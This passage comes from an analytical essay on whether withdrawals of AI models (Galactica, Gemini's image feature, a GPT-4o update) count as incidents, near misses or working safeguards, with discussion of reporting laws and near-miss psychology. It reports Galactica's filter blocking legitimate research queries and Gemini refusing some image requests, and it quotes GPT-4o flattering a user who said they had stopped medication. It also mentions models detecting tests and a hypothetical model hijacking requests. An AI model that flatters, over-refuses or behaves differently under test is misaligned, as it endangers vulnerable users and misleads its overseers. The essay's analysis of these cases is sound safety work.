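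Raghavan did not say whether "over time" meant during development or after launch. If Gemini became more cautious only after launch, tests before release could not have detected the change. He also did not say what the tuning involved. Ars Technica blamed "hidden AI diversity prompts" in a headline included in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 645*, which suggests that Google's software was adding instructions to users' requests.

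### The return of images of people

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff on 27 February that the company would relaunch the feature within weeks, but it took six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reported the return on 28 August. Google said in *New in Gemini* that it would introduce images of people over the following days, at first only in English and only for paying customers. Free users, who had been able to use the original feature, waited about a year. Ryan (2025) dated their access to February 2025, and Li, in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, found that only some free accounts had it at first.

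The new version replaced the Imagen 2 image model with Imagen 3. Google said it had also made technical improvements, expanded its tests and used red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Gemini would not make photorealistic images of identifiable people, any images of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

Those limits address different risks from the fault that led to the pause. Google's announcement included no results for historical scenes or for requests that specify a person's ethnicity, so readers could not tell how well it had fixed the original problem. By June 2026, Google was confident enough in images of people to offer a more personal feature. Sharon (2026) announced that eligible users in the United States could use Gemini for free to generate images of themselves from pictures in their Google Photos accounts.

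### Was Gemini's fault a safety matter?

People disagreed about what was wrong with Gemini. Google's first public apology was for "inaccuracies". Pichai told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called "completely unacceptable". Conservative commentators accused Google of anti-white bias, and Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist".

What counts as a fix depends on how the fault is described. If the fault was inaccuracy, Google needed to limit when Gemini varied the people it showed. Critics who saw a political agenda objected to the variation itself. Jack Krawczyk, Gemini's product lead, said Google would keep producing varied images for open-ended requests and adjust the tuning for historical ones. That plan addressed the complaint about accuracy but not the political one.

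There is little evidence that the images did concrete harm. The AI Incident Database lists the general public as the allegedly harmed party, but its editors write that the main impact "appears to be on Google's reputation". The database holds 35 reports on Gemini and three on Galactica, a difference that reflects press interest more than severity.

The OECD's monitor also gave conflicting labels to two articles about the same $90 billion fall in Google's market value. In *Google Gemini AI Generates Biased and Offensive Outputs* (2024), it labelled one an incident, counting the loss as harm to property, and the other background information, on the grounds that financial loss was not among its categories of harm.

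The historical images are a weak basis for calling this a safety failure, because most people can see that a picture of a Black Founding Father is wrong, whereas few could spot a false reference from Galactica. The refusals are a stronger basis, because drawing people of some ethnicities on request but refusing to draw others resembles discrimination, even if the consequences are minor. The case also exposed a weakness in Google's testing, which missed a conspicuous fault before launch and might miss a more dangerous one. Pichai's promised remedies included better launch processes and more red-teaming.

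### What the two cases share

| | Galactica | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Time in public | About two days | Three weeks |
| Who exposed the fault | Scientists, journalists and other users | Users on social media |
| What the company removed | The public demo | Images of people |
| What it left | Downloadable weights and code | Text answers and other images |
| What came back | No demo within a year | Images of people, after six months for paying users |
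| Documented effects | Blocked queries; no identified victim of false text | Offence, refused requests and damage to Google |

In both cases, safeguards caused part of the problem. Galactica's filter blocked research on AIDS, and Gemini's tuning against stereotypes produced historically inaccurate images. A record that describes such cases only as failures to stop bad output would miss the problems that the safeguards caused.

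Google's fault was easier to correct than Meta's, because Google could change its tuning, test the result and switch the feature back on. Galactica invented facts, a general weakness of language models that, as Ng wrote at the time, researchers did not yet have a clear way to fix.

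## The view that withdrawals are incidents

A developer can only withdraw a model that people have already been using. By then the fault has had hours or weeks to do harm, and a lack of recorded victims may mean only that nobody looked for them. Calling the event a near miss, in the ordinary sense, implies that nobody was hurt. OpenAI's longer account of the GPT-4o rollback gives no count of users harmed and describes no search for them. Three months later, Georgetown Law was still asking how the company had told users that the model was faulty. Someone who never read OpenAI's blog might have kept following the model's bad advice after the rollback.

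Developers are also likely to miss harm of this kind. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that when harm is spread thinly over many users, developers may learn of it only if those users report it.

The argument depends on how many people were exposed, so it is much stronger for a widely used product than for a short-lived demo. If N people use a model and each has a small, independent chance p of serious harm, the chance that nobody is harmed is about e^(−Np). The inputs in the following examples are all invented. Suppose 50 million people used the April update, a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users, and the risk to each was one in ten million. The chance that it harmed nobody would be less than 1%. If 100,000 people had tried Galactica at the same risk, the chance would be 99%.

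The April update almost certainly reached people in crisis. OpenAI estimated later that year that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, according to *AI Incident Roundup*, a periodic review of additions to the AI Incident Database (Atherton, 2025).

But the same arithmetic applies to the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI did not withdraw. With tens of millions of users, almost any version probably harms someone in a given week. To show that the April update was different, one would need to estimate the extra harm it did, N × (p_new − p_old), where p_old is the risk from the version before it. Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate either risk, and the earlier version was sycophantic too.

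### Evidence of harm from GPT-4o

The evidence most closely tied to the April update is the replies users posted while it was live. *ChatGPT cancels latest update after it became 'dangerously sycophantic'* (Griffin, 2025) reported complaints that ChatGPT encouraged people to stop important medical treatment. According to Georgetown Law, one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user, who was only pretending to have an eating disorder according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and got "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". These replies show that the fault was dangerous, but not that it injured anyone.

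The reports of serious injury concern ChatGPT more generally. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106* collects press accounts, published between March and June 2025, of chatbots that allegedly reinforced delusions. Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, reportedly followed ChatGPT's advice to misuse ketamine and cut himself off from other people. According to Georgetown Law, ChatGPT also told him he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed hard enough. In April, police killed Alexander Taylor, who had reportedly asked ChatGPT to reconnect him with an AI entity. Others ended up in psychiatric care against their will.

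The record lists GPT-4o, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and unnamed therapy chatbots as implicated, without matching each person to a version. Taylor died in the same month as the update, so the withdrawn version could have contributed, but the record does not establish that it did.

In some other cases, the dates make the update an unlikely cause. The database gives a date of 19 April, five days before the general release began, for one user's complaint that ChatGPT let them write a suicide letter without stepping in. It gives 26 May, almost a month after the rollback, for a case in which ChatGPT reportedly endorsed an autistic man's theory of faster-than-light travel before he went into hospital. According to the headline of the Wall Street Journal story behind that record, filed as the AI Incident Database's *Report 5576*, ChatGPT "admitted" making the man's delusions worse. This is poor evidence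 of cause, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of its effect on a person's health, and a sycophantic one might well agree that it was to blame.

Chat logs are better evidence because outsiders can see what the model wrote and in what order. The OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) covers a case in which journalists had detailed logs of the conversations. Even with those logs, outsiders cannot tell whether the man would have become ill without ChatGPT.

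The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming responses contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The entry's machine-written explanation presents this allegation as fact, saying the responses "directly contributed to these harms". It also presents OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o as a response to the suits. If so, the retirement was a withdrawal, but the entry gives no evidence for the link beyond the order of events.

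There is therefore good reason to think some people came to harm while relying on ChatGPT, but how much of that harm the chatbot caused is less clear. No public evidence ties a particular injury to the April update, and the plaintiffs could prove that GPT-4o harmed people without showing which version did it. To link an injury to the update, someone would have to match dated conversations to the version that produced them. OpenAI is best placed to do this, and the lawsuits may force it to disclose some of the records.

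### How the databases recorded the three events

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Galactica | Incident 399, classed as misinformation | Incident |
| Gemini images | Incident 645, classed as misinformation | Several entries, with conflicting labels |
| GPT-4o update and rollback | No entry among records added from April to July 2025 | Later entries on harm linked to ChatGPT and GPT-4o, labelled incidents |

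The AI Incident Database treats the model's bad output as the incident and the withdrawal as the company's response to it. It dates the Galactica record to the day of the launch and the Gemini record to the day before the pause. It also tags many of the Gemini articles, including Google's explanation, as "post-incident response".

The lack of a record for the sycophantic GPT-4o update is surprising. Atherton listed more than 80 records added in April and May 2025 and another 62 for June and July. They cover fake receipts made with GPT-4o and a customer support bot that invented a login policy, but not the update. The editors may have added a record later, since they number records when they process them, which can be years after the event. Still, the update had no record for at least three months, even though OpenAI itself linked it to mental health risks and Gemini's historical images had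 a record.

One explanation is that the database starts from reports that someone was harmed. The press covered the update mainly as an embarrassing fault. Stories about people whose lives were damaged came out weeks later and linked the harm to ChatGPT in general. The editors put several of those people into Incident 1106 but gave the man with the faster-than-light theory a separate record. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count one incident or many when one model harms many people. GPT-4o's sycophancy could therefore be counted as zero incidents, one or dozens.

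The OECD classes most articles in its entry on the Gemini pause as incidents. It classes one from Benzinga as "complementary information", its term for background, because the article concentrated on Google's response. It classes another as an incident partly because Google had responded, explaining that the harm had occurred "as evidenced by the suspension of the tool and public apology".

That reasoning is circular. If a withdrawal is proof of harm, every withdrawal is an incident by definition. A company that says nothing and leaves a faulty feature running will then have a cleaner record than one that withdraws it.

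A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, defines incidents in a way that suits withdrawals better. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it includes any sudden event that comes to public notice as "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" and that has done or might do harm. All three cases fit fairly easily, because each became a public crisis for the company and the definition does not require anyone to have been hurt.

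### Would the law have required a report?

Legal thresholds are much higher. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

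Article 73 sets the deadlines for reporting one. They are two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for the rest.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers death or injury that results from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, or from a loss of control over the model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, adopts California's definition.

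Based on what OpenAI has published, the GPT-4o rollback would not have been reportable under the EU definition. If OpenAI learned that a user of the update had died or become seriously ill and that the model had probably contributed, it would have to report the death or illness, and the rollback would be relevant only as the remedy. The definition covers harm that a system causes "indirectly", which matters because a chatbot harms people through what they go on to do.

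The most plausible grounds for calling Gemini's case an incident are fundamental rights. Its refusal to draw white people looks like unequal treatment, but a regulator would need to identify a specific obligation under EU law that Google had broken. The same applies to Galactica's blocked searches on minority groups, though that case is even weaker because the filter blocked the topics for everyone. Offensive pictures and invented references would not be enough to make either case an incident.

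None of the three would count as an incident under California or New York law. Even if investigators traced a suicide to the April update, the update would probably not meet the definition, because flattery is neither theft of the weights nor a loss of control as the law defines it. There is also no sign that the updated model deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. On the known evidence, an earlier version of the RAISE Act would not have covered the update either. According to Sidhu and colleagues, that version required death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage.

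None of these duties applied when the companies acted. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's starts on 1 January 2027. Article 73 of the EU Act covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and general chatbots are not normally in that class. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the article's start date, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Article 55 is more relevant to a repeat of the GPT-4o case, because since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

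### Offence, inaccuracy and the limits of the word

The main objection to the incident view is that it defines harm too broadly. Without a documented injury, the case for calling Gemini or Galactica an incident depends on offence and inaccuracy, and nearly every chatbot fault causes one or the other.

The OECD monitor's labels support this. In its entry on the Gemini pause, one explanation treats "unacceptable content" as harm to persons, and another cites a "right to accurate information". Its entry on Galactica cites an "obligation to provide truthful information". The OECD's definition covers human rights and obligations under applicable law, but it does not mention this right or this obligation. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Undermine Scientific Research Integrity* (2026) labels fake references in research an incident on the grounds that they harm the scientific community. The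 concern is reasonable and the practice is widespread, but if every invented reference in circulation is an incident, no database could list them all, and readers could not tell from the label whether an incident was a false citation or a death.

Defenders of a broad definition can answer that a database could solve the problem by including all these events and ranking them by severity, with offensive images at the bottom and deaths at the top. Some of the tools for this already exist. For example, the harm framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm.

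Severity grades are useful only if someone assigns them, however. The severity field in the OECD's entry on the Gemini pause says only "AI incident". Its entry on the GPT-4o lawsuits lists death among the types of harm but shows no severity.

Grading also works better for Gemini than for GPT-4o. Anyone can see the Gemini images, so an editor can judge how much they mattered. The argument for calling the GPT-4o rollback an incident is that its harm went uncounted. An editor who does not know whether the update led to no injuries or several deaths can grade only the danger of the fault and the number of people exposed to it.

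## The view that withdrawals are hazards or near misses

On this view, a withdrawal marks the end of a dangerous condition before anyone has shown that it caused serious harm. An editor who knows how dangerous the fault was and how many people it reached can record it as a hazard without establishing whether it hurt anyone.

The best reason to keep such records is that near misses are far more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and less than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, an organisation with ten near misses a month would wait two and a half years, on average, for its first harmful event. If both have the same causes, it would have plenty of time to fix them. The hospital figures cover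 only reported incidents, though, and the ratio for chatbots may be very different.

Galactica fits this view best. Meta closed the demo after about two days, and nobody identified a reader who had been harmed by believing its false science. The model was still dangerous, because it could give a non-expert a convincing explanation with references to papers that did not exist. Other language models also made things up, so a good record of the case could have warned developers and the public two weeks before ChatGPT brought the same weakness to a much larger audience.

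### Hazards without near misses

The OECD's definition of a hazard includes near misses, but separating the two makes withdrawals easier to classify. A hazard lasts as long as people can use the faulty model, while a near miss involves a particular person and moment.

A near miss with Galactica might have been a student copying an invented reference into a thesis and a supervisor catching it, but no such event is on record. The scientists who found false references knew they were false, and the journalist who got incorrect instructions for napalm was testing the demo. Their tests exposed the hazard without coming close to harm. By withdrawing the demo, Meta therefore reduced a hazard that had not led to any known near miss.

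A better candidate for a near miss is the conversation in which GPT-4o praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication, though outsiders cannot tell whether the claim was true or what happened to the user. If the claim was true and the user came to no harm, the conversation was a near miss. If the user fell ill because of the model's encouragement, it was a harm event. If the user made the story up, the conversation shows only that the hazard existed.

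| Case | Faulty condition | Known near miss | What remained after the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | Convincing false science, open to the public | None | Downloadable models with the same fault |
| GPT-4o | Extreme flattery in ChatGPT's default model | Possibly the user who claimed to have stopped medication | Milder sycophancy in the restored version |
| Gemini | Historically wrong images, and refusals to draw some people | None | No images of people until the relaunch |

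Meta and OpenAI each reduced a hazard without ending it, so a database that recorded the withdrawal date as the end of the hazard would be wrong in both cases.

Counting withdrawals is also a poor way to count near misses. The GPT-4o rollback may have followed thousands of near misses or none, and a record of the rollback alone does not show which. Hospitals learn from near misses by studying the details of each event. For a chatbot, those details are in the conversations, which the developer holds.

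### How people judge near misses

People often mistake a near miss for a success. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and clearly worse after a failure. They judged the manager by the outcome, although luck had helped to produce it.

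Further experiments tested whether near misses also change people's choices. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data on failures but gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. In these studies, people with near-miss information felt the risk was lower and chose the riskier option more often.

Some drop in caution is reasonable, because surviving a danger is weak evidence that it is smaller than it looked. Suppose a manager thinks a procedure fails either 10% or 30% of the time and considers the two equally likely, so the expected risk is 20%. After one run without a failure, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, lowers that risk to about 19%, which hardly justifies a bolder decision. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this kind of updating explained their results, but concluded that people came to feel safer without necessarily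 lowering their estimate of the chance of failure.

The same researchers, with Matthew Cronin, found a similar effect with natural disasters. According to ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), they asked roughly 100 business students and people interested in risk whether they would buy flood insurance for a new home in a hurricane-prone area. One group heard nothing about near misses, another heard of one the year before, and the third heard of one or more in each of the past three seasons. According to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, people told of near misses chose less insurance, and some chose none. In a second experiment, people told of near misses were less willing to evacuate from a hurricane. Risk experts made the same mistake as the general public.

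Describing a near miss differently can reverse its effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people underestimated later danger and took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were more inclined to take precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern held for household evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and across different levels of expertise.

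In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls it a "resilient" reading when people conclude that they coped, and a "vulnerable" one when they conclude that they almost failed. Personality also affects which reading people favour. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 respondents, that measures a person's tendency towards one reading or the other. Scores on the scale helped predict how people responded to a near-miss scenario.

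The evidence from real disasters is less clear. Dillon describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996, Bertha and Fran. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. That experience only slightly influenced their decisions about Fran. None of these studies involved AI developers, so they are better evidence of a common bias than of how strongly it affects any one company.

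### How companies describe their withdrawals

The GPT-4o rollback can be read as reassuring or alarming. In the reassuring reading, users complained, and OpenAI noticed within days and restored a safer version before anyone had shown serious harm. In the alarming reading, the model did well in OpenAI's formal tests, managers launched it despite some testers' doubts, and the fault came to light because the flattery was crude enough for users to mock. OpenAI was also content to return to the milder sycophancy of the March version.

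OpenAI promised "more balanced behavior" in its first statement, which was closer to the reassuring account. The second statement was closer to the alarming one, because in it OpenAI listed the warnings it had missed and called the launch the wrong decision. If the experimental findings also apply to AI companies, the second statement should have made OpenAI's staff, and other developers who read it, more cautious about the next release than the first did.

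Meta's announcement about Galactica mentioned no fault, and Meta's chief AI scientist argued that the feared misuse of language models had largely not happened. The experiments show the danger of this reasoning, which treats the lack of harm so far as a sign of safety. A year later, the Galactica paper's first author wrote that the team had "lost situational awareness", which is much more useful to anyone planning a similar launch than either earlier statement.

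Google's chief executive called Gemini's responses unacceptable, which treats the episode as a failure rather than a near miss. But he described the damage as offence and bias. A reader could conclude that Google needed to avoid offending people, without noticing the wider problem that its tests had missed an obvious fault.

Public anger probably protected all three companies from the mistake described in Dillon and Tinsley's first study, because it's hard to regard a launch as a success when the press is ridiculing it. The bias is more dangerous when a company fixes a problem before outsiders notice, because nothing marks the launch as a failure. Leaders can counter the bias. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that Peter Madsen and colleagues found NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency and when they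 emphasised a project's significance.

A record of a withdrawal should therefore explain what part luck played. For GPT-4o, that would mean recording that no launch test measured sycophancy and that users' complaints prompted the rollback.

### What near-miss systems collect

Other industries have collected reports of near misses for decades. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in the United States in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that near misses and harm events often go through the same reporting system. Nuclear power and civil aviation also appear to accept reports of weaknesses before any event has occurred, so their systems can cover both hazards and near misses.

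Mandatory reporting mostly covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, while near-miss reporting is usually voluntary. The best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American airlines, but NASA runs the system and removes the names of the people who report. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Pilots and other staff can therefore report mistakes without much fear for their jobs.

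An equivalent system for AI could have been useful in April 2025. The OpenAI employees who discussed the new model's sycophancy on Slack might have sent a confidential report to an outside body, which could have asked other developers whether they had seen the same fault.

A good report also needs detail. Wei and Heim recommend collecting information about the user and about communications between users or systems. For a chatbot, the essential details are the conversation, the model version and what the user did next. The developer has the conversation and the model version, but often only the user or the user's family knows what the user did next.

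Most users will not report problems to a government agency. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. AI companies are often both manufacturer and service provider, so they are likely to receive most complaints about their chatbots. But not every developer has a channel for reporting harm, and existing forms do not always have a place to describe what happened.

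Copying the aviation system may not be enough. The US Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left. Wei and Heim expect similar difficulties in AI, where developers compete fiercely and keep technical details secret. Labour unions help to run another of the FAA's reporting programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

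### Near misses in AI rules

AI laws cover near misses poorly. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require harm before a developer has to report. The EU definition makes a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights, and California's clause on models that deceive their developers does not require harm. New York's law, which uses California's definition, will have the same gap.

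China's 2023 rules on generative AI, by contrast, require companies to report "illegal content" to the government, according to Wei and Heim. This duty applies whether or not anyone is injured, but only if the content is illegal. A reply that praises someone for stopping their medication could be very dangerous without being illegal.

Few countries have a working system for sharing near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information available up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Because the assessment combined the two, it is unclear how many had such arrangements for near misses alone.

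Under these definitions, a company that repeated any of the three withdrawals would not have to report it as a near miss in the EU, California or New York. Any public record of it would depend on the company's own account, journalists and the editors of voluntary databases.

### How far "could have" reaches

Critics of the hazard view can object that almost any chatbot could have caused harm. ChatGPT launched with the same tendency to invent facts as Galactica and had far more users. If Galactica was a hazard, so were ChatGPT and every later model that made things up, and the label doesn't distinguish the models that companies withdrew from the ones they kept available.

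Treating withdrawals as near misses also risks recording false alarms. According to *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an association for workplace health specialists, most people see near misses as false alarms until something bad happens. Sometimes they are right, and nobody can prove that Galactica would have misled anyone if Meta had left the demo open for another month.

An equally broad definition works in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, as quoted by Georgetown University, counts any occurrence in operating an aircraft that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation". But aircraft have a fairly narrow use, and investigators know a lot about how flights go wrong. People use chatbots for many more purposes, from recipes to medical advice, so an editor needs to name the possible harm and explain how it could have happened.

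For GPT-4o, one route to harm runs as follows. A user with a serious mental illness tells ChatGPT that they have stopped taking their medication. The model praises the decision, the user stays off the medication, and they become ill. Posts from April 2025 show replies like the one in the second step. Exposure then gives a sense of scale. The extra harm from a new version is roughly

N × a × (b_new − b_old) × c

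Here N is the number of users and a is the share who bring the model this kind of problem. The b terms are the chances that the new and old versions give the dangerous reply, and c is the chance that such a reply leads to injury.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 50 million people use the update and one in 10,000 of them, or 5,000 people, raises the problem. If the chance of a dangerous reply rises from 10% to 60%, 2,500 more people receive one. If 1% of those people come to harm as a result, the update harms 25 people.

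c is very hard to know, but a developer can measure b without waiting for people to be hurt, by giving both versions the same test messages. An editor could then record the route, the exposure and the rise in dangerous replies, and leave the number of injuries blank.

The three cases differ under this standard. The GPT-4o update qualifies easily, because it could plausibly have led to serious harm and had a very large audience. Galactica qualifies as a minor hazard, since a student or journalist could have trusted an invented reference, but the demo was open for only two days. The case for Gemini's historical images is weak, because most viewers would notice the mistake. ChatGPT at its launch would qualify more clearly than Galactica, although OpenAI never withdrew it. That answers part of the objection, but it also means a list of withdrawals would leave out some of the larger hazards.

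Gomez and colleagues propose a stricter test for urgent reports made before any harm is confirmed. There must be little time to act, severe and irreversible harm must be highly likely without action, and no single organisation must be able to see both the danger and its results. The GPT-4o update meets the third condition because OpenAI could see conversations but not what users did afterwards. Nobody has shown that it meets the second, and Galactica and Gemini clearly do not. The test suits emergencies, but it would exclude most of the near misses that make such records useful.

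They also question whether "hazard" is the right word for psychological harm from chatbots, which they see as a continuing harm spread thinly over many people, with no clear beginning or end. On this view, GPT-4o's sycophancy was already doing damage before April, and the update made it worse. They suggest monitoring the rate of harm and raising an alarm when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Such an alarm might have caught the sudden jump in flattery in April 2025, but a developer that made its model slightly more sycophantic with each update could stay below the threshold every time.

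## The view that withdrawals are successful interventions

On this view, a withdrawal is a safeguard that worked. Developers cannot test a model for everything that millions of people will do with it. If some faults will reach the public whatever the developer does, a safe developer is one that notices and reverses them quickly.

OpenAI made a version of this argument after the GPT-4o rollback. It tests extensively for the severe dangers it knows about, but it wrote that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it find subtler problems, such as changes in tone. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave four reasons why tests before release miss dangers:

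- The tests are immature and cannot cover every use of a general-purpose model.
- Some dangers appear only when a model meets other software, other organisations and malicious users.
- A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over.
- Some harms take a long time to develop.

The second and third reasons look stronger now than they did in 2023. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026) that tests of single AI agents cannot always predict how a group of them will behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs than before of detecting when it was being tested.

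A model can also become more dangerous after release. Users may find new ways to extend what it can do, or the developer may update it with less testing than the original had. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and it expected the April update to be fairly subtle.

Reversing faults quickly can do as much good as testing better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's models contain 100 faults. Its tests catch 90, and each of the other ten stays in service for 30 days, for a total of 300 faulty days. The developer could cut that total to 30 by improving its tests to catch 99 faults, or by keeping the same tests and reversing each fault after three days. The faster response may well be cheaper. But counting days leaves out how harmful each day is, and a quick rollback doesn't help someone who acts on dangerous advice in the first hour.

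### The deployment corrections framework

Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish five kinds of "deployment corrections", their term for the steps a developer can take against a danger after releasing a model.

| Kind of correction | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block some people, or admit only approved ones |
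| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, outputs, users or applications |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can take in at once, or remove a feature |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes uses, or stop the model from browsing the web or using other software |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut its power or destroy it |

They had catastrophes in mind, such as a model that helps someone design a new pathogen, but they also expected companies to shut down models over lesser harms and gave Galactica as an example. In their framework, Google's pause of Gemini's images of people counts as a limit on capabilities, and a rollback counts as a shutdown of the current version, with an older one as the fallback. The framework also covers actions other than withdrawals, such as banning a single user for misuse.

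A developer can combine these steps. In one invented scenario, a company lets users send its model more prompts per hour, and people use the model to build agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company learns of this from journalists. It restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, then spends several months identifying the culprits before lifting the limit again.

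O'Brien and colleagues borrowed the order of work from cybersecurity:

1. **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, what evidence will trigger action and who can order it. It also arranges fallbacks for customers.
2. **Monitoring.** It keeps testing the model after release, watches how people use it and investigates warnings.
3. **Execution.** It contains the damage, works on the cause and alerts the authorities or other developers where appropriate.
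4. **Follow-up.** It decides whether the model is safe to restore, tells customers what happened and finds out why its earlier checks missed the fault.

Preparation matters most when there is no time to ask permission. In another scenario, a model starts hijacking other users' requests while the chief executive is asleep, and the head of the security team shuts it down because the plan allows it. In a milder, real case, Microsoft's chief technology officer credited preparation with reducing red tape when the company repaired its Bing chatbot in 2023.

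### Scoring the GPT-4o response

OpenAI's handling of the April 2025 update does better on the later stages than on the first.

| Stage | In OpenAI's favour | Against it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | It could restore the previous version in about a day | No launch test measured sycophancy | Weak |
| Monitoring | It reviewed usage and feedback over the first weekend | Users were already complaining in public | Fair |
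| Execution | It edited the system prompt, then began a rollback the next day | The restored version was also sycophantic | Fast, but incomplete |
| Follow-up | It published a detailed review within days | It described no effort to reach users who had taken bad advice | Good, with a gap |

OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the launch, so the weak score for preparation does not rely on hindsight. Under the framework, those discussions should have led to a way of measuring sycophancy and a level at which OpenAI would act.

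On execution, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containing a fault from removing its cause. The prompt edit and the rollback contained the most extreme flattery. To remove the cause, OpenAI had to change how it trained its models, which took months. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that if a developer does not know whether an older version shares the fault, it may need to withdraw that version as well. The company in the hijacking scenario refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked it for the fault. OpenAI went back to the March version even though its chief executive had complained about it.

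### Prevention had already failed

O'Brien and colleagues accept that a failure is still a failure even if the developer recovers from it well. They call prevention "the best cure" and worry that competition will tempt developers to play down risks before launch and rely on corrections afterwards.

The argument from the limits of testing applies only to faults that reasonable tests would have missed, so it also fits the three withdrawals badly. Sycophancy tests already existed in 2025. The Galactica paper's first author later admitted that Meta launched the model "without checks". Google staff would probably have seen Gemini's problem if they had asked it for a few pictures of the Founding Fathers.

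Part of the problem with GPT-4o was that managers, not the testers who felt uneasy about the April update, had the authority to stop it. O'Brien and colleagues describe the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line pause it, and which Amazon adapted so that customer support staff could pull a product after reports of defects. A similar rule at OpenAI would have let any one of the uneasy testers hold up the update. A company that stops for every doubt will often stop needlessly, and staff who see too many false alarms begin to ignore them. But a short delay to a routine personality update would have done OpenAI very little harm.

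It is therefore fair to say that OpenAI reversed the update quickly, but misleading to file the whole episode as a success.

### A safeguard or a response to bad publicity?

It is also unclear who detected the faults. OpenAI was monitoring usage and feedback the same weekend that users were publicly mocking the model, so its monitoring may have found the problem or only confirmed it. Google's pause looks more like a response to publicity, because it came about three weeks after launch but within two days of the complaints spreading widely.

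Relying on the public is not always a weakness, and O'Brien and colleagues list user reports and news coverage among the sources a developer should monitor. But complaints reveal only the faults that people notice and dislike. In the hijacking scenario, the service shuts down automatically for most users once customers mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. That trigger would probably have failed in April 2025, because the people who tried the flattering model had tended to like it. A model that flattered more subtly might have drawn few complaints of any kind.

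Several kinds of evidence would help to show that a safeguard had worked:

- dated internal records in which staff or an automatic alert flagged the fault before complaints spread;
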